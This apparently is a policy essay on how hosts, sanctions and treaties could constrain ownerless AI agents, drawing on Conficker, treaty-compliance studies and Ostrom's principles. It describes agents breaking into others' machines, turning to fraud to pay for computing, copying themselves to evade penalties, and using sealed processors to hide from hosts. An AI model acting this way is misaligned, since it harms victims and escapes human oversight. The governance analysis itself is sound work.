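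The members were much prouder of having kept the author from using the botnet for a major attack. They may be right, but the Rendon Group relied mainly on interviews with 15 members, who were judging their own work. It also says the author did not seem to have tried very hard and may have been put off by the publicity.

Members most often regretted not preparing for a long campaign. People with full-time jobs had checked lists of names at night and at weekends, and some burned out. The review recommends hiring two or three people to track the daily work and agreeing early on who may use the data. It also recommends storing the data in a single trusted place, because the members included competitors. By late March the main mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions or to be sure that the worm's author was not among them. The group had already split into smaller teams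 in mid-March as it grew, and members later wished they had done so sooner.

Piscitello concludes that blocking names at the registries doesn't scale, because an attacker can add names more easily than registries can block them. Some country registries would not act without a court order, and even a day's delay mattered when the list of names changed daily. Piscitello also warns that nobody had yet needed to fight several such programs at once. A coalition against AI agents might have to do so from the start.

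Even so, he does not want formal bodies to replace volunteers, since some people can help only informally. ICANN instead created a fast procedure for excusing registries from their contracts in an emergency. Hosts could agree on something similar for AI in advance, such as a named contact at each company and a standard request to suspend an agent. They would also need a way to undo mistakes. The coalition's members took down a few legitimate websites whose names happened to match the worm's lists, and restored them when the owners complained.

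Blocking Conficker's domain names worked because the infected computers were waiting for instructions. An autonomous agent can keep operating without them, so hosts would have to cut off its computing power or its money.

### What it costs to run an agent

A sanction may work better if it targets money. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that the need to pay for computing is the only limit on copying that comes from the nature of AI itself. A large language model uses expensive chips and electricity every time it runs, whereas a worm costs almost nothing to run.

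Some models are already cheap to run. Qu and colleagues cite the Chinese company MiniMax, which put the cost of running its M2.5 model continuously at about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $168 a week. They also cite a developer's 2025 LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If that agent had cost a dollar an hour to run, it would have had about $32 left to pay for servers, tools and failed attempts. One person's account of one good week is weak evidence that agents can support themselves, and Qu and colleagues complain that benchmarks rarely measure income and costs together.

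Hosts could stop an honest agent that earns little more than it spends, even if some of them kept serving it. Suppose the agent earns $1.20 an hour and spends $1 on computing. If most hosts turn it away and the rest charge $1.50 an hour, it will run out of money. But a fraudulent agent that earns $10 an hour can easily pay $1.50. Partial refusal could therefore eliminate the poorest honest agents while the most successful criminal ones keep running. Freezing a criminal agent's funds would be more effective than raising its costs, provided somebody can find the money before the agent moves it.

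An ownerless agent could also avoid paying for machines by breaking into other people's. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' machines in July. The owners of any machines it used would at least want the agent gone, as the victims of the Morris worm did.

### Decentralised computing markets

An agent that the large cloud companies refuse could turn to a decentralised computing market such as io.net or Render, where people rent out their own graphics processors. Hu and Rong explain that programs on a blockchain match each job with a machine and pay the machine's owner in crypto tokens. Phala, another network, runs jobs inside sealed processors, so the machines' owners can't tell which agent to refuse. Nvidia has built similar protection into its recent AI chips, which makes it practical to run larger models this way.

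The earlier calculation assumed that a market's 10,000 machine owners act independently, so a sanction would fail because about 100 would still accept a job even if each refused 99% of the time. But the owners are not fully independent, because they all use the same software to find customers and get paid. If that software rejected jobs without a registered identifier, it would block them on every machine in the market. Sealed processors could help, since they can prove which program they are running without revealing its data. However, the people who run these markets would have to want such a rule, and they sell their service partly on its resistance to outside control.

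Users of a blockchain have occasionally acted together against a program. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Most users switched to a revised version of the blockchain that returned the money, while a minority kept the original, which still exists. Hu and Fangting cite this to show how hard it is to stop even one program. It also shows that users can stop one when enough money is at stake, but they are unlikely to split a network over every fraudulent agent.

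Hu and Rong describe how these markets work but give no figures for their size. The markets' capacity matters because scattered gaming graphics cards could be enough to keep an agent running but not to run thousands of copies of a large model.

### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosting companies deliberately ignore complaints and advertise this to criminals, who call them "bulletproof". Governments have tried to cut these companies off. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host that served ransomware gangs and other criminals. Aeza's managers then began moving its operations and setting up new companies. In November 2025 the Treasury also sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it said was a front for Aeza.

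A host can change its name much as an agent can, but it moves more slowly because it has to acquire machines, internet addresses and connections. The companies that supply these can recognise it. Sanctions work less well where the local government protects the host and local carriers keep it connected. Other states would then have few options short of force, which international law rarely allows.

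### Whether to exclude every ownerless agent

Hosts also have to decide whether to refuse only agents with a record of crime or every agent without an owner. Ball favours the narrower rule because a full ban could push agents into crime, much as Ball thinks the War on Drugs made the drug trade more harmful. If lawful agents are allowed to trade, they have an income to protect, and some may do useful work very cheaply.

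The case for excluding them all begins with the possibility that an agent could multiply on an honest income. Suppose it makes a surplus of 20 cents an hour and each new copy needs $1,000 to get started. It could pay for a copy in about seven months. If every copy did the same, there would be more than 250 of them within five years, without any breaking the law. Agents can also attract money without working. In 2024 Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account, obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its admirers launched a crypto token that was briefly worth $1 billion.

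Good behaviour at the start may not last either. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to keep its income up may discover that crime pays better, even if its developer meant no harm. Hu and Fangting expect agents without owners to drift as markets reward whatever keeps them running. They compare these agents to free-ranging cats, which survive so well without people that they kill more than a billion birds a year in the United States. Hu and Fangting's fictional standard allows no ownerless agents.

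Ball expects competition among agents to push the price of simple online work down to what it costs them to run. That would slow their growth, which answers part of the objection. But it also creates a difficulty for the narrower rule, because an agent that barely covers its costs has little to lose by turning to crime except its continued existence, and it may not value that if other copies share its goals.

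Admitting agents could also encourage people to release more of them. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which an agent sends part of its surplus back to its developer, who would profit more if the agent could trade openly. Governments could prevent some of these releases by punishing people who release ownerless agents, since people can be deterred even where their software can't. They could still let hosts serve lawful ownerless agents that already exist. This seems better than banning all agents or admitting them without restriction, though it would do nothing about agents that escape or outlive their owners.

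The choice between the two rules depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose there are 1,000 ownerless agents, and a ban stops 800 of them while the other 200 live by crime. If hosts follow Ball's policy and admit lawful agents instead, and 10% of all ownerless agents still turn to crime, there will be 100 criminals, so Ball's policy is better. But if honest income lets the population grow to 3,000, there will be 300 criminals, and the ban is better. The two policies are equally good at 2,000 agents, assuming that each criminal does equal harm.

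Researchers could estimate some of these quantities. They could test how well a ban would work by asking hosts to run a harmless agent labelled as banned, and recording who accepts and at what price. They would need a large sample, because even if 100 hosts all refused, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%. Blockchain records could show how quickly agents like those on Spore.fun build up money and pay for successors.

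Measuring the effect on crime would take an experiment. Researchers could put agents with small budgets in a closed market, bar half of them from honest work, and give all of them chances to cheat. If most of the barred agents ran out of money and stopped, the result would support exclusion. If they survived by fraud while the others stayed honest and grew slowly, it would support Ball.

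## Do rules without enforcement change behaviour?

If sanctions often fail to reach AI agents, institutions may have to depend on governments and companies keeping rules that nobody enforces. Members of the Antarctic Treaty mostly keep it although it has no penalties, but Soviet whalers broke their quotas for decades. Studies of many treaties and communities give a better idea of what usually happens than single cases like these. Most of these studies concern trade, pollution, forests and fisheries, so applying their findings to AI is an inference.

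### A review of 224 treaty studies

Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. Steven Hoffman and colleagues spent ten years looking for every quantitative study of a treaty among more than two countries, and published the results in 2022. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies, Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 reported enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus.

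Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Researchers found no significant intended effect from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that child labour decreased under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and increased under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The second result needs caution because almost every country ratified that convention within a few years, leaving few non-ratifying countries for comparison.

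Outside trade and finance, the team examined four features that negotiators can choose to include. Only enforcement was associated with better results. The team defines enforcement as a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion, that a court, committee or other authority can impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for the Paris Call, which relies mainly on disclosure, and for anyone who expects inspection to work without penalties. But transparency may still be necessary, because authorities can't punish violations they don't know about.

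Poirier told Nautilus that trade treaties worked with or without an enforcement clause. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* suggests this is because trading partners exchange concessions, so a country that raises its tariffs can expect others to raise theirs. A trade treaty without a formal penalty therefore still has an informal one, much like the boycott in Hadfield and Weingast's model. A treaty against torture lacks this penalty, because no government would respond to another's torture of prisoners by torturing its own.

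Retaliation could enforce some AI agreements more easily than others. If members gave each other access to chips or cloud markets, they could withdraw it from a member that cheated. A promise to test dangerous models is harder to enforce this way, because a state that stopped testing its own models in reply would endanger itself.

The team also found that treaties did better when fewer countries negotiated them, and that effects were larger when measured at signing than after ratification. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. It is at least as likely that governments sign when they have already decided to change. Such choices also make the result on enforcement harder to interpret. Governments may accept penalties mainly where they expect to comply, which would make penalties look more effective than they are, or insist on them where cheating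 is most tempting, which would make them look less effective.

Later writers have not settled the matter. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a comment on the agreement that members of the World Health Organization adopted in May 2025, cites research that found various mechanisms secured compliance even with "soft" law. It also warns that governments can manipulate reports on their own preparations for epidemics. Van Elteren, introducing the Antarctic study of 2026, cites research on a 1985 protocol against sulphur dioxide. The countries that ratified it cut their emissions, but researchers could not attribute the cuts to the protocol.

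### Ostrom's eight principles

Villages have a better record than treaties. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described communities that managed shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations, and proposed eight principles that their institutions seemed to follow. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 91 studies. It also coded 77 cases and split three of the principles in two.

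A case supports a principle if the community had the principle and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. The last column of the table below gives the ratio of supporting cases to cases that do not fit.

| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| 1. Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
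| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
| 4. Somebody monitors | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| 5. Penalties that start small and grow | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
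| 6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| 7. The government lets users organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| 8. Small institutions nested in larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Successes differ from failures most clearly in whether the monitors are accountable. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that both had guards. In one, households hired the guards, paid them and checked their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no say, and people were starting to take too much wood. The Soviet whaling inspectors fit this pattern, since the whaling ministry paid them. An AI company's internal monitors, however honest, also answer to the company.

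Graduated penalties did less to separate the two groups, so who monitors may matter more than how punishment works. This can't be proven from these numbers, because many studies did not mention every principle, so each row rests on a different set of cases. A researcher who admires a village may also be more likely to describe its good monitoring.

Some critics doubt that close communities need penalties. In a Zimbabwean district that managed its water fairly well, people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus. A 2024 experiment reported in *Learning from regulatory failure* gives penalties more support. In it, 96% of groups sharing a resource agreed on how to conserve it, but only about a third set up penalties. The groups with penalties typically ended with about 11% more tokens, the measure of cooperation. But these groups had chosen penalties themselves, and groups that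 cooperate well may also be better at agreeing on penalties.

Several of Ostrom's principles assume a small and stable community. Users can decide who belongs only if they can tell one another apart. Monitors answer to users who can meet and dismiss them. A small first penalty works as a warning because the offender will still be there next month, whereas an AI agent might respond by copying itself to another host. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful communities shared a more basic trait, their members' vulnerability to one another. Large AI developers may share it, since one company's disaster could bring regulation on all of them, but an ownerless agent that can leave probably doesn't.

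Cox and colleagues did not test large systems, but they think proportional benefits, dispute settlement, nested institutions and participation in rule-making could plausibly work at a larger scale. Proportional benefits look hardest to provide for AI, because a host that refuses a dangerous agent bears the whole burden of refusing and gets a tiny share of the benefit.

### High compliance and easy promises

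Governments seem to keep most of the treaties they sign. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) recommends assuming that states tend to comply, but concedes that nobody can prove they do. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

They give three reasons for their assumption. Officials save time by following a rule instead of repeatedly recalculating the national interest. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, so they have less cause to break them later. And governments, like people, feel some obligation to obey the law.

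Chayes and Chayes argue that when a state does break a rule, the cause is usually not a decision to cheat. The wording may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or staff to carry out its promise, or the change may take years. On this view, clearer rules, technical help and openness improve compliance more than penalties do. This explanation plausibly applies to many AI commitments. For example, a developer that promises outside testing "where appropriate" can skip a test without clearly breaking its word.

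Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but doubt that this shows penalties are unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She finds that the orchestras in two districts make equally many mistakes at concerts, although one has cut its rehearsals by 75%, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But that orchestra may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose what to promise, so high compliance may only show that their promises were easy to keep.

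Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country answers cheating with two periods of high tariffs. The largest cut that such threats can sustain is about 37%, and that requires a threat to end cooperation for ever. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper treaties need harsher penalties whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

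The first two American-Soviet agreements on strategic weapons fit the argument. The 1972 agreement froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and the 1979 agreement would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Later treaties made deep cuts without penalties. Downs and colleagues accept these as possible exceptions, but point out that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time.

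Trade rules became more demanding as the penalties for breaking them became stronger. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced GATT's machinery in 1995, rulings and retaliation went ahead unless every member objected. An AI treaty could copy this rule, so that a state caught breaking a red line could not veto the response. But appointing the WTO's appeal judges still required consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. A losing country could then stall a case by filing an appeal that could not be heard.

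States have also cheated deliberately. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, signed by the main naval powers, Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded its announced size by a fifth. The excess was thousands of tons, too much to be explained by an ambiguous clause.

Chayes and Chayes wrote in a footnote that members of the whaling convention "complied fully with the quotas" and that the quotas had simply been too high. Their article appeared in spring 1993, a few months before Yablokov revealed the Soviet fraud. A high compliance rate may therefore mean that the rule was easy to follow, that states felt bound by it, or that nobody had caught the cheats.

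Downs and colleagues are more convincing about what compliance figures can show, though Chayes and Chayes are probably right about many everyday failures to comply. Possible AI rules differ greatly in how much they would require governments to change. Most governments would lose little by promising not to release ownerless agents, so they might well keep that promise without penalties, but it might change little of what they do. The leading countries would lose a great deal under a cap on training, and the record gives little reason to expect them to comply without enforcement.

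### When only three states will act

Even a state that wants a problem solved may prefer others to solve it. The economist Scott Barrett studied this difficulty in self-enforcing treaties, which each state joins and stays in only if it gains by doing so. In a simple example of this kind of model, each of 100 states chooses whether to act. A state that acts gives up 2.5 and provides every state, including itself, with a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone therefore ends up 1.5 worse off. If all 100 act, each gains 100 − 2.5 = 97.5.

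Suppose treaty members do whatever is best for them as a group. With k members, each member's action is worth k to the group and costs 2.5. Two members would therefore do nothing, while three or more would all act. Each member then gets k − 2.5, and each outsider, which does not act, gets k.

| Members | Each member gets | A member who left would get | Each outsider gets | An outsider who joined would get |
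|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 97.5 | 99 | none | none |

Only a treaty with three members is stable. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop acting and the leaver loses its gain of 0.5. A fourth member would do better outside, because the other three would keep acting and its gain would rise from 1.5 to 3, so no outsider joins the three. With three members, the world gains 292.5 in total, about 3% of the 9,750 that full cooperation would bring. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to disease, describes the members' response as a carrot and stick, since they do more when a state joins and less when one leaves. In this example, the threat of doing less deters a member from leaving only if its departure would make the rest stop acting altogether.

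Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves for a model of this linear type that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem. In the example, raising the cost of acting to 59.5 would make a treaty of 60 stable, but full cooperation would then bring each state only 40.5. Large treaties are thus easier to sustain when they achieve less. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, caution that economists reached this pessimistic consensus using models with particular formulas.

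Members can improve the result by penalising states that stay out. *Earth stewardship* attributes part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, to its threat to restrict trade with countries outside it. Suppose each member of the treaty in the example withholds trade worth 0.05 from every outsider, without losing anything itself. A state loses 2.5 by joining and gains 1 from its own action, a net loss of 1.5. Once 31 states have joined, staying out loses a state 1.55, so the rest want to join too, but it is hard to get the first 31 to join together.

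The Montreal Protocol may be weaker evidence than it looks, because Downs and colleagues cite Barrett and others who found that its early cuts were roughly what producers would have made anyway. That criticism applies less to the full phase-out that members agreed on from 1990. For AI, access to chips could play the role that trade played in the Protocol, as in O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", as long as the few countries that can make the best chips keep cooperating.

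The example also assumes that every state's action adds the same benefit. This would not be true of a ban on ownerless agents, because an agent refused by 99 countries can still run in the hundredth. If the benefit of 100 arrived only when all 100 states acted, any state that left would lose 100 to save 2.5, so a treaty of all 100 would be stable. But it would also be fragile, because everyone would lose the benefit if one government failed to police its hosts, whether through hostility or incompetence. A treaty on the largest training runs is easier to make work because it needs only the few countries where companies can carry them out.

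### How precedents mislead

Institutions that last leave more evidence than those that collapse. A mining camp that agreed on a code left a document that Umbeck could find a century later, while one that broke up in a fight may have left nothing. Suppose that 20 of 100 institutions without penalties survive, and that historians study half of the survivors but only 5% of the failures. They would then study ten successes and four failures, and unenforced rules would seem to work 71% of the time when the true figure is 20%.

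A precedent can also succeed because little was at stake. The Antarctic Treaty is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, since no one had missiles there to remove. People have proposed it for decades as a model for the Arctic, and in October 2008 the European Parliament called for an Arctic treaty inspired by it. But the five Arctic Ocean coastal states had already said in the Ilulissat Declaration that May that they saw no need for a new comprehensive legal regime. The law of the sea already gave them rights they wanted to keep.

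One part of the Antarctic approach was later used in the Arctic. In 2018 nine countries and the European Union agreed not to start commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean for at least 16 years after the agreement took effect. Ice had kept fishing fleets out, so nobody had to give up a catch. Similarly easy promises about AI are possible mainly for things that nobody yet profits from, and the chance to make them may not last long.

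Writers on AI compare it to nuclear weapons more often than to Antarctica. Hatz lists the usual objections to the nuclear comparison: AI has uses throughout the economy, inspectors can't easily detect software, private companies do most of the work, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that a comparison between different technologies can still supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies would fail, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing.

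The second use is the most convincing because it gives negotiators a condition to look for. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They think the treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping others from getting the bomb, and they doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until those powers reach a similar understanding. By contrast, the serious discussion of international control of the bomb in 1946 shows only that governments may discuss radical plans for AI after a shock.

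The same few years of nuclear history can also provide precedents both for and against secrecy. In works Hatz covers, Katja Grace concludes that the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord emphasises that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and infers that rivals would stay close behind even a very secretive AI project. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe worry more that secrecy damages deliberation and trust.

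Comparing one institution before and after a change is usually more informative than comparing it with AI as a whole. The arrival of observers on whaling ships allows such a comparison, though whales were also becoming scarcer. Port inspectors could run a cleaner test by choosing at random which ships to examine more often, then comparing those ships' later records with the others'. Cloud companies could do the same with AI agents by randomly assigning some customers to stricter checks and measuring how many later broke the rules.
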